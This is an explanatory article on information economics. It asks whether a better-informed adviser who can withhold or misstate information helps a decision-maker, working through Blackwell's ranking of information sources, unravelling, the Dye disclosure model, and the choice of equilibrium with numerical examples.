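# Do better informed advisers lead to better decisions when they can withhold what they know?

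## What does it mean for an adviser to know more, and for a decision to be better?

People often have to make decisions based on advice from someone who knows more than they do. A patient relies on a surgeon, an investor on a broker, a minister on a department, and the overseer of an AI assistant on the assistant's own account of its work. The adviser may want something different from the person who decides. For example, a surgeon may earn more by operating, and a broker by selling. Whether the person who decides should still want the adviser to learn as much as possible depends on what the adviser can do with that knowledge, and in particular on whether the adviser can withhold some of it.

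Economists model these situations with an *adviser* (also called the "sender" or "expert") and a *decision-maker* (the "receiver"). The *state of the world* is the uncertain fact relevant to the decision, such as whether a patient needs an operation. The adviser learns something about the state and sends a message, and the decision-maker hears it and picks an action. Both start with the same probabilities for the possible states, called the *prior*. Each also has a *payoff*, a number for how good a given action is for them in a given state. Their interests conflict in any state where the best action for one is not the best for the other. The conflict is usually partial. For example, a surgeon who gains from operating still does not want the patient to die during the operation.

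A decision is better when it gives the decision-maker a higher *expected payoff*, which is the average payoff calculated before anyone learns anything. A single outcome is a poor guide because chance can make a sound decision turn out badly or a foolish one turn out well. The adviser's payoff doesn't count, so a change that raises it but leaves the decision-maker's expected payoff the same makes the decision neither better nor worse.

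### Ranking sources of information

Sometimes it is easy to tell that one person knows more than another, as when one has a clear photograph and the other has a blurred copy of it. The mathematician David Blackwell built a theory on this intuition. In his theory, one source is *more informative* than another if adding noise to the first would produce the second. Economists call the noisy version a *garbling*.

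Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives an example with two states and a test that identifies the true one three times in four. Someone with two independent readings of the test can ignore the second and have the same information as someone with only one, so one reading is a garbling of two. Each source can be written as a matrix with a row for every state and a column for every possible result, where each entry is the probability of that result in that state. If Q is the matrix for the better source and P the matrix for the worse, P is a garbling of Q when QM = P for some matrix M with non-negative entries and rows that sum to 1. In this example, multiplying by M keeps the first result and drops the second.

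The noise M must be the same in every state, as *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) states explicitly. Noise that varied with the state would itself reveal information about the state. For example, if a thermometer fails only in frost, anyone who sees it fail learns that there is frost.

By Blackwell's theorem, Q is more informative than P in this sense exactly when every decision-maker, whatever its payoffs and its prior, can expect to do at least as well with Q as with P. It is easy to prove that a more informative source is at least as good for everyone. Suppose somebody has a good plan for acting on P. The holder of Q can randomly add the noise M to what Q reveals and follow the same plan on the result. Each action then has the same probability in each state as it did with P, so the holder of Q can expect to do at least as well. The converse is harder to prove. It requires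 showing that if P is not a garbling of Q, then P gives a strictly higher expected payoff in some decision problem. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved the easy direction in general but the converse only for two states, and wrote that the general case was unknown. Sherman and Stein then proved the converse for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that restriction.

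"At least as well" includes the possibility of no gain. In Liang's case, suppose the two states are equally likely and the decision-maker earns 1 for naming the right one and 0 otherwise. It earns 0.75 on average with one reading and the same with two, because a second reading that agrees with the first doesn't change its choice, and one that disagrees returns it to even odds. The second reading becomes useful when mistakes bring larger losses. Suppose acting earns 1 in the good state and loses 4 in the bad one, while not acting earns 0. A single favourable reading makes the good state 75% likely, which is too low to justify acting, so one reading doesn't improve the payoff. Two favourable readings raise the probability to 90%, and acting then earns 0.5 on average. Since both readings are favourable 5 times in 16, the overall expected payoff is about 0.16.

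The ranking is also incomplete. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) describes it as a partial order, which means that for many pairs of sources, neither is more informative than the other. For example, a test that detects only measles and a test that detects only mumps can't be ranked, because some decisions depend on one disease and some on the other. Economists can rank more pairs if they narrow the class of decisions. The Lehmann order, for example, covers only problems in which higher actions suit higher states, and it allows some kinds of noise that vary with the state. Blackwell's stricter standard is the useful one for judging whether an adviser "knows more", because it rules out the explanation that a bad result came from the adviser learning the wrong sort of thing.

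The ranking is about replacing one source with another, and doesn't settle what happens when the decision-maker has both. A measurement with error variance 2 can be a garbling of one with error variance 1, but Liang points out that the worse measurement still adds information to the better one if their errors are independent.

### Why the guarantee needs a lone decision-maker

For someone deciding alone, free information can never have a negative value. Write u for the payoff, a for the action and s for the signal that the decision-maker sees:

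value of s = E[ max over a of E(u | s) ] − max over a of E(u)

The first term is the decision-maker's average payoff when it sees the signal and chooses its best action. The second is the highest average payoff it can get with no signal. The difference cannot be negative, because the decision-maker could ignore the signal and take the action it would have taken without it.

Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) note in *Value of information in noncooperative games* that the guarantee may still fail when people reason imperfectly or when other players are involved. They illustrate the second case with a market in which two firms make the same product. If both firms choose their output at the same time, they earn equal profits. If one firm, the follower, sees the other's output before choosing its own, it has strictly more information but earns less. Suppose the price is 1 minus total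 output and production costs nothing. When the firms choose at the same time, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. When the follower can look first, the leader produces 1/2, the follower's best reply is 1/4, and the follower earns 1/16.

The follower can't protect itself by threatening to ignore what it sees. Once the leader has produced 1/2, the follower's best reply is to cut back, and the leader knows this, so the threat is not credible. Looking in secret would not have harmed the follower. A decision-maker who takes advice can face a similar problem. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) includes a proof that facts the decision-maker learns before the adviser speaks may leave it worse off, in some games with as few as three states, three actions and two messages.

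The difficulty is greater with an adviser, because someone other than the decision-maker holds the new knowledge. The decision-maker can ignore a message but cannot make the adviser forget. For example, a broker who knows which of two funds suits a client better, but not which pays the higher commission, has no reason to steer the client toward the worse fund. Once the broker learns the commissions, the broker knows strictly more but also has a reason to steer the client toward the fund that pays more.

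An adviser's message can depend on the state only through what the adviser has learned, so the message is a garbling of the adviser's knowledge. A better-informed adviser could therefore send the same messages as a worse-informed one by leaving out the extra detail, but it may not want to. A decision-maker who knows what sort of adviser it is dealing with will also read the same words differently. In *A two-person game of information transmission*, Green and Stokey (2007) studied how better information affects the adviser and the decision-maker when their interests may differ.

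### Four forms of communication

How freely the adviser can use its knowledge depends on the rules of communication. Economists work with four main sets of these rules.

In *verifiable disclosure*, the adviser can hide evidence but cannot fake it. For example, a drug company might leave a failed trial out of its file, but it cannot forge a successful one. Much then depends on what the decision-maker infers when evidence is missing.

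In *cheap talk*, the adviser is also free to lie. He can send any message without penalty, and nobody can check it. A message should influence the decision-maker only if she has reason to think the adviser would have said something else in a different state.

In *costly signalling*, sending a message leaves the adviser worse off by an amount that depends on what the adviser knows. A long warranty costs the maker of a reliable car little but would ruin the maker of a bad one, so offering it can inform buyers when a boast would not. A fine for false statements works similarly.

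In *Bayesian persuasion* the adviser commits, before it learns the state, to a rule for what it will reveal. For example, a company might fix the design of a trial in advance and bind itself to publish the results, whatever they are. It can choose a design that makes bad news less clear, but it cannot change the rule after seeing the results.

### Equilibrium, and which one to compare

What the adviser should say depends on how the decision-maker will interpret it, and how the decision-maker should interpret it depends on what the adviser tends to say. Game theorists handle this circularity with the idea of an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which each side does as well as it can given the other's strategy, and the decision-maker's beliefs follow Bayes' rule (the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence) wherever it applies. The rule doesn't apply to a message that the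 adviser's strategy never produces, or to silence if the adviser never stays silent, so game theorists need some other assumption to specify what the decision-maker would believe in those cases.

Many games of advice have several equilibria. Cheap talk always has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the adviser's messages convey no information. If the decision-maker ignores every message, the adviser gains nothing by making the messages informative, and if the messages are unrelated to the state, the decision-maker is right to ignore them. This equilibrium exists even when the two sides want exactly the same thing, though in that case there is also one in which the adviser reports everything and the decision-maker believes it.

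The result of a comparison can therefore depend on which equilibria are compared. Suppose a well-informed adviser and a poorly informed one both share the decision-maker's interests. Comparing the babbling equilibrium for the well-informed adviser with the honest equilibrium for the poorly informed one will make knowledge look harmful. Bertschinger and colleagues make the general point that changing the information in a game also changes its equilibria, and sometimes their number, so it is somewhat arbitrary which equilibrium before the change is paired with which one after.

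Any claim that a better-informed adviser helps or hurts must therefore specify an equilibrium. Choosing the best equilibrium for the decision-maker assumes that the two sides will settle on it. Choosing the worst is more cautious, since the decision-maker gets at least that payoff in any equilibrium. Theorists can also use a further test to select an equilibrium. For verifiable disclosure, one such test gives the adviser a tiny reward for disclosing everything it has and keeps the equilibrium that survives, known as the *truth-leaning* equilibrium. The choice of equilibrium can change which of two advisers counts as better for the decision-maker.

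### An example with three states

A small example lets us compare the four forms of communication using the same numbers. The state is A, B or C, and the decision-maker either acts or does not. Not acting gives both sides a payoff of 0.

| State | Probability | Decision-maker's payoff from acting | Adviser's payoff from acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | +1 | +1 |
| B | 0.3 | −1 | +1 |
| C | 0.3 | −1 | −2 |

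An operation could fall into one of three cases. In case A, the patient needs it. In case B, the patient doesn't need it, but it goes smoothly and the surgeon collects the fee. In case C, the patient doesn't need it and it goes wrong, which leaves the surgeon worse off despite the fee. Patient and surgeon would both want the operation in A and both want to avoid it in C, but in B only the surgeon would want it.

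Suppose two advisers have these same payoffs but different information. The "coarse" adviser learns only whether the state is A, while the "fine" adviser learns the exact state. Since lumping B and C together turns the fine adviser's information into the coarse adviser's, the coarse adviser's information is a garbling of the fine adviser's. The fine adviser therefore knows more in Blackwell's sense.

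With no advice, acting would give the decision-maker 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.2 on average, so it does not act and gets 0. With honest advice from either adviser, it acts only in A and gets 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 on average. The fine adviser's extra knowledge does not help here, because the decision-maker would not act in either B or C. No form of communication can give the decision-maker more than 0.4, which is what it would get if it saw the state itself, and no equilibrium can give it less than 0, since it can always ignore the advice and not act. If its payoff differs between the two advisers, the difference must come from what they choose to say and how the decision-maker interprets it.

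## If an adviser can hide facts but cannot lie, does more knowledge help?

Under verifiable disclosure, the decision-maker can believe everything the adviser shows it, but still has to judge what the adviser might be hiding. In the simplest case, the decision-maker judges this so well that the adviser hides nothing, and a more informed adviser can only help. When the adviser sometimes has nothing to show, it can get away with hiding bad news, and whether the decision-maker should want a more informed adviser is less obvious.

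### Unravelling

Suppose a job applicant has taken a test with marks from 1 to 5, all equally likely. The employer wants to set a salary as close as possible to the mark, and the applicant wants the highest salary she can get. She can show her certificate or withhold it, and the employer knows she has one.

If no applicant ever showed a certificate, the employer would pay for the average mark, which is 3. Applicants with a 4 or 5 would then earn more by showing theirs. Once they do, only applicants with a 1, 2 or 3 stay silent, and the employer pays silent applicants 2. An applicant with a 3 now gains by showing her certificate. That leaves the 1s and 2s, whose average is 1.5, so an applicant with a 2 shows hers as well. In the end the employer treats silence as a mark of 1, and every applicant's salary matches her mark.

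Economists call this process *unravelling*. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, trace the argument to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. *Hotelling Lectures* (2023) points out that unravelling works even if an adviser's only options are to prove exactly what it knows or say nothing, provided that it strictly gains whenever the decision-maker thinks better of it.

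Unravelling reveals everything the adviser knows to the decision-maker, so by Blackwell's theorem the employer can expect to do at least as well with a more accurate test. This holds even when the adviser would prefer otherwise. The applicant with a 2, for example, would prefer that the employer had never heard of the test.

The argument depends on there being a limit to how bad the state can be, and Hummel and colleagues show that it can fail without one. If marks could be arbitrarily low, then whatever salary the employer paid silent applicants, there would always be some whose marks merited less and who would gain by staying silent. The argument also depends on disclosure being free and on the decision-maker drawing the right conclusion from silence. It most often fails, however, because the decision-maker doesn't know whether the adviser has any evidence.

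### An adviser who may have nothing to show

If the employer isn't sure that the applicant took the test, someone with a low mark can stay silent and pass for someone who never took it, because people who never took it can't prove that. An employer who treated every silent applicant as a 1 would badly underpay some of them.

Ronald Dye modelled this situation in 1985, and Jung and Kwon developed the model in 1988. *Information Transmission in Voluntary Disclosure Games* (Lichtig and Weksler, 2023) uses it as the opening example. With probability q, the adviser obtains a piece of evidence about the state; otherwise it learns nothing. An adviser with evidence can disclose it or pretend to have none. The decision-maker then chooses a number. Its loss is the square of the distance between that number and the state, so its best choice is its average estimate of the state. The adviser wants the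 number to be as high as possible.

In equilibrium, the adviser discloses evidence that points to a state above some threshold v and hides evidence that points below it. The decision-maker therefore hears silence both from advisers with no evidence and from advisers with bad evidence, and it responds with the average state across the two groups. That response must itself equal v, because otherwise some advisers near the threshold would want to switch. Write H(v) for the probability that an adviser's evidence, if it has any, points to v or lower. Then:

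v = [ q·H(v)·E(state | evidence points to v or lower) + (1 − q)·E(state) ] / [ q·H(v) + (1 − q) ]

Take a state that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and evidence that reveals it exactly. The chance that the evidence points to v or lower is then v, the average state in that range is v/2, and the average state overall is 1/2. Putting these into the equation and multiplying out gives

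q·v² + 2(1 − q)·v − (1 − q) = 0

and, writing s for the square root of 1 − q, the positive solution is

v = s/(1 + s).

The decision-maker loses nothing when the adviser discloses. When the adviser is silent, they may be hiding a state between 0 and v, or they may know nothing, in which case the state could be anywhere. Together, these two cases give an expected loss of v²/3. The adviser is silent with probability s. The table also gives the loss with an honest adviser who discloses everything they know.

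| Chance that the adviser has evidence (q) | Threshold (v) | Chance of silence | Expected loss | Expected loss with an honest adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.414 | 0.71 | 0.057 | 0.042 |
| 0.75 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.021 |
| 0.96 | 0.167 | 0.2 | 0.009 | 0.003 |

The decision-maker does better as q rises, even though a silent adviser becomes more likely to be hiding something. At q = 0.75, half of all silent advisers have evidence, and at q = 0.96 four in five do. Hiding hurts the decision-maker in every row after the first, and the gap between the last two columns widens slightly between q = 0.5 and q = 0.75, from 0.0155 to 0.0162. But this is outweighed by the gains to the decision-maker, who hears from more advisers with something good to disclose and can read silence more accurately.

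### Why better evidence helps

An adviser can also know more by having more precise evidence, without having evidence more often. Suppose q is still 0.75, but the test shows only whether the state is above or below 0.5. If the adviser discloses that the state is above 0.5, the decision-maker chooses 0.75. Disclosing that it is below 0.5 would lead to a choice of 0.25, so the adviser stays silent and the decision-maker chooses 0.35, the average state across all silent advisers. The expected loss is 0.046. With the exact test, the loss falls to 0.037 and the choice after silence falls to 0.333.

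Lichtig and Weksler proved that this holds in a much more general setting than the Dye model. In their setting, there may be many pieces of evidence, such as the results of several tests, and the adviser may hold any subset of them. If each piece becomes more informative in Blackwell's sense, the decision-maker's expected payoff rises or stays the same (Proposition 1).

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

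- The adviser always wants a higher action, whatever the state.
- The decision-maker chooses a number, has a single best number in each state, and has a payoff that is concave in the number. Concavity means that a sure action is at least as good for it as a gamble with the same average.
- The adviser can hide any of its evidence, at no cost, but cannot fake any.
- The errors in different pieces of evidence are independent once the state is fixed.
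- The improvement doesn't change which pieces of evidence the adviser obtains in each state. Bad states may produce fewer documents than good ones, for example, so long as the pattern stays the same.
- The two sides play the truth-leaning equilibrium. The adviser discloses everything unless it strictly gains by hiding something, and if it shows a set of evidence that the decision-maker never expected to see, the decision-maker assumes that there is nothing more.

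With several pieces of evidence, the equilibrium can be very complicated, and the adviser may have to choose at random between disclosures. Lichtig and Weksler avoid solving for it by first supposing that the decision-maker could commit in advance to an action for every possible disclosure. With the better-informed adviser, it could then get the same outcome as with the less informed one. In the example with the two tests, it would promise to choose 0.75 whenever the adviser proves a state above 0.5, and 0.35 after any other disclosure or silence. An adviser with the exact test would have no reason to hide anything, and the expected loss would be 0.046, the same as with the rough test.

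Copying is harder when the worse evidence is a noisy version of the better evidence, because the decision-maker has to add the noise. When the adviser discloses the better evidence, the decision-maker randomly draws a result that the worse evidence could have produced. It then takes the action that its best rule for the less informed adviser prescribes for that result.

The copied rule works only if it doesn't lead the adviser to hide evidence, so Lichtig and Weksler check each way of hiding it. An adviser who hides the improved piece gets the action for a smaller file. Under the original rule, a smaller file never led to a higher action than a larger file that contained it, because otherwise an adviser with the larger file would have left something out. An adviser who shows the improved piece but hides another faces the same random draw, and each result leads to an equal or lower action.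 This holds because the noise is the same in every state, and so is unrelated to the rest of the adviser's evidence.

The decision-maker's payoff is concave, so it can then improve on the copied rule by replacing each random draw with its average action. The best rule the decision-maker could choose is at least as good as this improved rule, so a decision-maker who can commit never loses from better evidence.

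Most decision-makers cannot commit to a rule in advance and choose what looks best after seeing the evidence. To cover them, Lichtig and Weksler use a theorem from *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017), which applies to a class of disclosure games that includes Lichtig and Weksler's model. In these games, the truth-leaning equilibrium gives the decision-maker as much as the best rule it could commit to. This equivalence covers only rules without random draws, so the proof has to average the draws out.

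Hart and colleagues use the example of a professor negotiating a salary with a dean to explain why commitment is useless here. The dean wants to pay what the professor is worth. Half of professors have no evidence of their worth and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad evidence and are worth 30. Without commitment, those with good evidence show it and get 90. Those with bad evidence hide it, so the dean can't tell them from those with none and pays both groups their average of 50.

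The dean would like to pay professors with bad evidence less than those with none, but they will show bad evidence only if it earns them at least as much as silence. Promising more for bad evidence than for silence would separate the two groups, but it would give the higher salary to the professors who are worth less. The dean therefore does best to pay both groups the same, and the best single salary is 50, which is what they get without commitment. An adviser with more evidence can always pass for one with less, but never the reverse, so the decision-maker can usefully treat them differently only when the one with more evidence deserves the higher action. In that case, that adviser discloses the evidence without any promise.

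Hart and colleagues apply this to the right to silence in criminal trials. In the United States, a court may not hold a defendant's refusal to provide information against him. In their model, a court that committed to ignoring silence could do no better than one that drew the natural inference from it, so they conclude that the law should allow the inference. They treat accurate verdicts as the only goal, which leaves out other reasons for the right, such as protecting people from coercion.

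Lichtig and Weksler also explain the intuition behind their result. Better evidence is more useful to the decision-maker when the adviser discloses it, and it can remove opportunities to mislead. In a truth-leaning equilibrium, an adviser that hides part of its evidence gets a higher action than the decision-maker would choose knowing everything the adviser knows. If more precise evidence distinguishes this adviser from the one it was imitating, the action falls towards the right level.

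### Obtaining evidence more often

In the table for the Dye model, the evidence was always exact and only the chance of having it changed. Proposition 1 doesn't cover such changes, but Lichtig and Weksler's Proposition 3 does. Suppose the adviser obtains each piece of evidence with a fixed probability that doesn't depend on the state or on what else the adviser has obtained. If any of these probabilities rises, the decision-maker's expected payoff rises or stays the same.

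The proof again has the decision-maker copy the less informed outcome. Suppose the chance of having evidence rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A decision-maker with the power to commit could act on disclosed evidence two times in three, and otherwise respond as if the adviser had stayed silent. It would then act on evidence in half of all cases, as before. The adviser still has no reason to hide evidence, because disclosure leads to an action at least as high as the response to silence two times in three, and to that same response otherwise. Averaging the random draws and applying Hart and colleagues' theorem completes the proof.

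Independence is a strong requirement. It rules out cases where a company's records are more likely to survive if they are favourable, or where an investigator finds a second document only because the first one mentioned it. Lichtig and Weksler found that when independence fails, the decision-maker can be worse off if the adviser obtains more evidence.

### More scepticism and better decisions

A theorem about the adviser's side of the same games might seem to suggest the opposite. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, found that when the decision-maker comes to believe that the adviser has more evidence, it responds less favourably to whatever the adviser discloses.

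To state this exactly, he describes each adviser by the evidence it holds. Let t be an adviser that could pass for another, t′, by hiding something. Let g be the decision-maker's original beliefs about which advisers it might face, and let f be its new beliefs. The new beliefs expect "more evidence" if, for every such pair,

f(t)·g(t′) ≥ f(t′)·g(t)

which means that the adviser with more to hide has become relatively more likely. Rappoport proves that when this holds, every adviser gets an equal or lower action in the equilibrium that is best for the decision-maker, whatever the decision-maker's preferences. The converse also holds when both sets of beliefs allow for the same advisers. If every adviser does worse under f for every possible decision-maker, then f expects more evidence than g in this sense.

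He connects this with the "CSI effect" in criminal trials. He cites a study by Shelton, Kim and Barak in which jurors who knew more about forensics were less likely to convict on the same evidence. A juror who believes police can usually obtain DNA will find a case without it weaker. This suggests a prosecutor should prefer jurors who expect little evidence. The same reasoning explains why an adviser benefits from a reputation for honesty, since an honest adviser who stays silent is more likely to have nothing to show.

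In the Dye model, the scepticism arises because only bad evidence stays hidden, so when evidence becomes more likely, a silent adviser is more likely to have bad evidence. This explanation no longer works when there are several pieces of evidence. Rappoport gives the example of a prosecutor looking for witnesses. The prosecutor may find one who saw the defendant commit the crime at about 8 a.m., and then perhaps another who saw him commit it at about 11. One witness strengthens the case, but two contradict each other and ruin it. In equilibrium, prosecutors with one or both of these witnesses end up in the same position as those with none.

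If jurors come to expect more witnesses, this mixed group changes in two ways. Some prosecutors who had no witness now have one good witness, which raises the average strength of the group's cases. Others go from one witness to two, which lowers it. Rappoport shows that this average still falls overall because of how groups form in the decision-maker's best equilibrium.

A better-informed adviser can still be good for the decision-maker. Rappoport's theorem is about how high an action each adviser gets, while Lichtig and Weksler's is about how well actions fit the state on average. The table shows both effects. As q rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the response to silence falls from 0.414 to 0.333, so an adviser with no evidence does worse, as does one hiding a state of 0.2. But the decision-maker's expected loss also falls, from 0.057 to 0.037.

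However, the average action across all advisers stays at 0.5 for every value of q, because the decision-maker always chooses its average estimate, and Bayes' rule keeps those estimates correct on average. Each adviser gets the same or less than before, but more of them now have evidence, and those with good evidence get more than they would by staying silent. Rappoport warns against reading his result as a claim about overall welfare. He changes what the decision-maker believes about the adviser's evidence but holds the adviser's actual evidence fixed. If the actual evidence changes too, the adviser's average payoff can rise.

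Lichtig and Weksler add that giving an adviser more evidence, as Rappoport defines it, would typically change the probabilities of the states too. In Rappoport's model, the adviser's evidence also determines what the decision-maker would want to do, so making some kinds of evidence more likely can make the world itself better or worse on average. They therefore built a model that separates the state from the evidence about it, so that they could compare the decision-maker's payoff before and after the adviser gets more evidence.

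### How much depends on the choice of equilibrium

The guarantee applies only to the truth-leaning equilibrium, and disclosure games often have other equilibria. Hart and colleagues show this by changing the professor example slightly. Professors with only good evidence are now worth 102, and 5% of professors have both good and bad evidence and are worth 42. In one equilibrium, both groups show the good evidence and get their average value, 90, while everyone else gets 50.

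In another equilibrium, no professor shows any evidence and the dean pays everyone 60. This holds because the dean would assume that anyone who showed good evidence was probably hiding bad evidence too, and would pay them less than 60. The dean then gains nothing from the professors' evidence, however good it is. Truth-leaning rules this equilibrium out. It requires the dean to take the unexpected good evidence at face value and pay 102 for it, so professors who have it would come forward.

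The A/B/C example shows that the choice of equilibrium can also change which adviser is better. The decision-maker wants to act only in state A, while the adviser wants it to act in A and B but not in C. Suppose each adviser can either prove exactly what it knows or stay silent.

The decision-maker gets 0.4 in every equilibrium with the coarse adviser, who learns only whether the state is A, because the two want the same action whatever the adviser learns. If the state is A, the adviser can prove it and get the action it wants. If the state is not A, B and C are equally likely, so acting would give the adviser (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5 on average. The adviser would then rather the decision-maker did not act, and can ensure this by proving that the state is not A.

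The fine adviser, who learns the exact state, can also give the decision-maker 0.4. This happens if the adviser proves A and the decision-maker acts only on that proof, which an adviser in B cannot provide. But in another equilibrium, the adviser stays silent in A and B and proves C. A silent adviser is then in A with probability 0.4/0.7, or about 57%, so the decision-maker acts on silence and gets 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. The adviser has no reason to break its silence in A, since the decision-maker acts either way. In B, silence gets it an action that it could not get by telling the truth, and in C it discloses to prevent the action.

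A tiny reward for disclosure removes this second equilibrium. An adviser in A can prove its state and still get the action, so the reward is enough to make it disclose. Silence can then come only from B or C, so the decision-maker stops taking the action when the adviser is silent. This returns the decision-maker's expected payoff to 0.4, the same as with the coarse adviser. Without the reward, a cautious decision-maker who judges each adviser by its worst equilibrium would prefer the coarse adviser, who guarantees 0.4, to the fine one, who guarantees only 0.1.

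Lichtig and Weksler's theorem doesn't cover this case, because the adviser doesn't want the same thing in every state and the decision-maker has only two actions to choose from. *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Action Evidence Games* (2020) shows that a truth-leaning equilibrium may not exist when the number of actions is finite, so it is safer to apply the small reward directly, as here. The pattern of hiding B but revealing C also appears in more realistic settings. Hummel and colleagues found that firms disclose extremely bad news and withhold moderately bad news when managers' interests are roughly aligned with investors' and investors don't know whether there is any news. Managers who care only about a high share price do the opposite.

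Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, give an example where it is hard to defend picking an equilibrium because it suits the decision-maker. An incumbent politician knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing policy would be better, each equally likely, and can prove which or stay silent. He wants only to be re-elected. The voter gets 0.9 from keeping him, 1 from electing the challenger with the better policy, and 0 from electing the other challenger.

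In the voter's best equilibrium, she learns the truth and gets 1. This requires her to treat silence as strong evidence for one side, say the left, so that an incumbent who stays silent loses as surely as one who speaks. But an incumbent has the same reason to stay silent whichever side the truth favors, so she has no good basis for reading silence as a sign of either. If she reads it as no news, she re-elects him and gets 0.9, the same as if he knew nothing.

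Gieczewski and Titova propose a test that rejects an equilibrium if some group of advisers could announce a joint change of behaviour, benefit from it when the decision-maker believes them, and leave no outsider both able and willing to join. Only silence passes this test in the politician's case, but every truth-leaning outcome passes it in the games that Hart and colleagues studied. The second result supports the choice of equilibrium behind Lichtig and Weksler's theorem using the adviser's incentives, whereas Hart and colleagues relied on a small preference for the truth.

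The choice of equilibrium matters less if the decision-maker can commit. *A More Informed Sender Benefits the Receiver* (2023) considers advisers with *transparent motives*, whose payoff depends on the action taken but not on the state. Suppose the decision-maker can commit either to adding noise to the adviser's message or to a rule for acting on it. Then making the adviser better informed never lowers the decision-maker's best or worst equilibrium payoff.

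When the adviser never gains by revealing everything, the range of equilibria can be very wide. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies cases such as a buyer (the adviser) who can prove facts about how much she would pay before the seller (the decision-maker) names a price. If she proved her exact value, the seller would charge that amount and she would gain nothing from buying, so the first step of unravelling never happens. The seller can also assume that any unexpected disclosure comes from a buyer with the highest value consistent with it, which discourages buyers from departing from whatever pattern has been established.

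Ali and colleagues prove that in such cases almost any division of payoffs that some way of informing the seller could produce can also arise in an equilibrium of the disclosure game. Besides the two features just described, they assume that a slight change in the seller's beliefs need not change its decisions much, and that no single type of buyer is a large share of the market. They note that the result doesn't apply to the classic setting of Grossman and Milgrom, where the adviser with the best news strictly gains by revealing it and full disclosure is the only outcome.

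For example, if the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and the good costs nothing to make, a seller with no information does best by charging 0.5. Half of buyers accept, so the expected profit is 0.25. With full information, the seller charges each buyer her value and earns 0.5 on average. By Ali and colleagues' theorem, the seller's equilibrium profit can be almost anything between these two figures, even though the buyer's knowledge is the same throughout.

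Truth-leaning helps less here than it does for the dean. It rules out every equilibrium in which some worthwhile sales don't happen, so the buyer and seller together must get the full 0.5. But Ali and colleagues show that almost any split that gives the seller at least 0.25 is still possible. At the low end of that range, the seller earns no more than it could by ignoring the buyer's disclosures.

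## When does an adviser who can hide evidence do more harm by having more of it?

Lichtig and Weksler's guarantee for extra evidence does not cover every case. More evidence can leave the decision-maker worse off if the adviser's chance of obtaining it depends on the state, if the adviser can choose to show only part of its evidence, or if the adviser has to pay to show it.

So far, advisers have become better informed by getting sharper evidence or more pieces of it. They can also become better informed if the set of pieces they hold comes to depend more closely on the state. For example, if only safe factories can get a certificate, having one shows that a factory is safe, even if nothing is written on the certificate.

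### A document that lets a bad adviser pass for a better one

Lichtig and Weksler use a small example to show how differently these changes can work. The state is 0, 6 or 7, each equally likely. As before, the decision-maker loses the square of its error and the adviser wants a high number, but this adviser always knows the state. The only possible imitations are that an adviser in state 0 or 7 can pass for one in state 6.

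Suppose the adviser is a builder and the state is what his work is worth to a client. Every builder has a licence. Builders worth 7 also have an award, and builders worth 0 also have a court judgment against them. Builders can hide any of these documents but can't forge them. A builder worth 7 shows his award, and the client chooses 7. A builder worth 0 hides the judgment and shows only his licence, which is all a builder worth 6 has. The client can't tell these two apart and chooses 3, the average of 0 and 6. She is off by 3 in two cases out of three, so her expected loss is 2/3 × 3² = 6.

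Now suppose the licensing office stops giving licences to builders worth 0. They can no longer pass for builders worth 6, so the client learns every builder's worth and her loss falls to zero. Conversely, extra evidence can harm the client. If builders worth 0 start with only the court judgment and then receive licences, her expected loss rises from zero to 6, because they can now pass for builders worth 6. The builders already knew their own worth, so the licences don't make them any better informed.

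The office could also make the licence sharper by printing any court judgment on it while still licensing everyone. A builder worth 0 could then not show his licence without revealing his worth, so the client's loss would again be zero, as the theorem about sharper evidence requires.

The third change is in how closely the builder's documents depend on his worth. Loosening that link can reduce the client's expected loss. Suppose the judges of the award become careless and give it to half of the builders worth 6. A builder's documents are now less informative about his worth, yet the client's expected loss falls from 6 to about 4.1.

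This happens because fewer good builders are left in the group that shows only a licence. Two thirds of that group are now worth 0, so the client chooses 2 instead of 3 and comes closer to the truth about the worst builders. She chooses 6.67 when she sees an award, which is a small error for builders worth either 6 or 7. Builders worth 6 who miss out on the award do worse than before, but their losses don't outweigh the client's gains elsewhere:

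1/3 × 2² + 1/6 × 4² + 1/6 × (2/3)² + 1/3 × (1/3)² ≈ 4.1

The copying argument behind Lichtig and Weksler's theorem fails here. To reproduce this outcome under the careful judges, the client would have to promise an even chance of 2 or 6.67 to a builder who shows only a licence, and 2 to a builder who admits to a court judgment. Every builder worth 0 would then hide the judgment and take the gamble.

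### When some states leave more evidence than others

In the Dye model from the previous section, the adviser has either one exact piece of evidence or none. We can use it to isolate the effect of letting the chance of having evidence depend on the state. Let the state x be equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In each row of the table, the adviser has evidence half the time on average, but the states in which it has evidence differ from row to row.

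| Chance of evidence in state x | Adviser discloses above | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| x (good states leave more evidence) | 0.322 | 0.029 |
| 1/2 in every state | 0.414 | 0.057 |
| 1 − x (bad states leave more evidence) | 0.476 | 0.078 |

With no advice at all, the loss would be 0.083, so an adviser whose evidence comes mostly from bad states is nearly useless. Such an adviser hides most of what it finds. Advisers who have no evidence are mostly in good states, but the decision-maker has to respond to them in the same way as to those hiding bad news. When good states produce more evidence, most silent advisers are in bad states whether or not they are hiding something, so a single low response suits them all fairly well.

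Lichtig and Weksler compare the pattern in the first row with an adviser who has evidence in every state. In the first row, having evidence is a good sign about the state, whereas if the adviser always has evidence, having it reveals nothing. But an adviser who always has evidence can't claim to have none, so unravelling reduces the loss to zero. A closer link between the state and what the adviser holds therefore doesn't guarantee better decisions.

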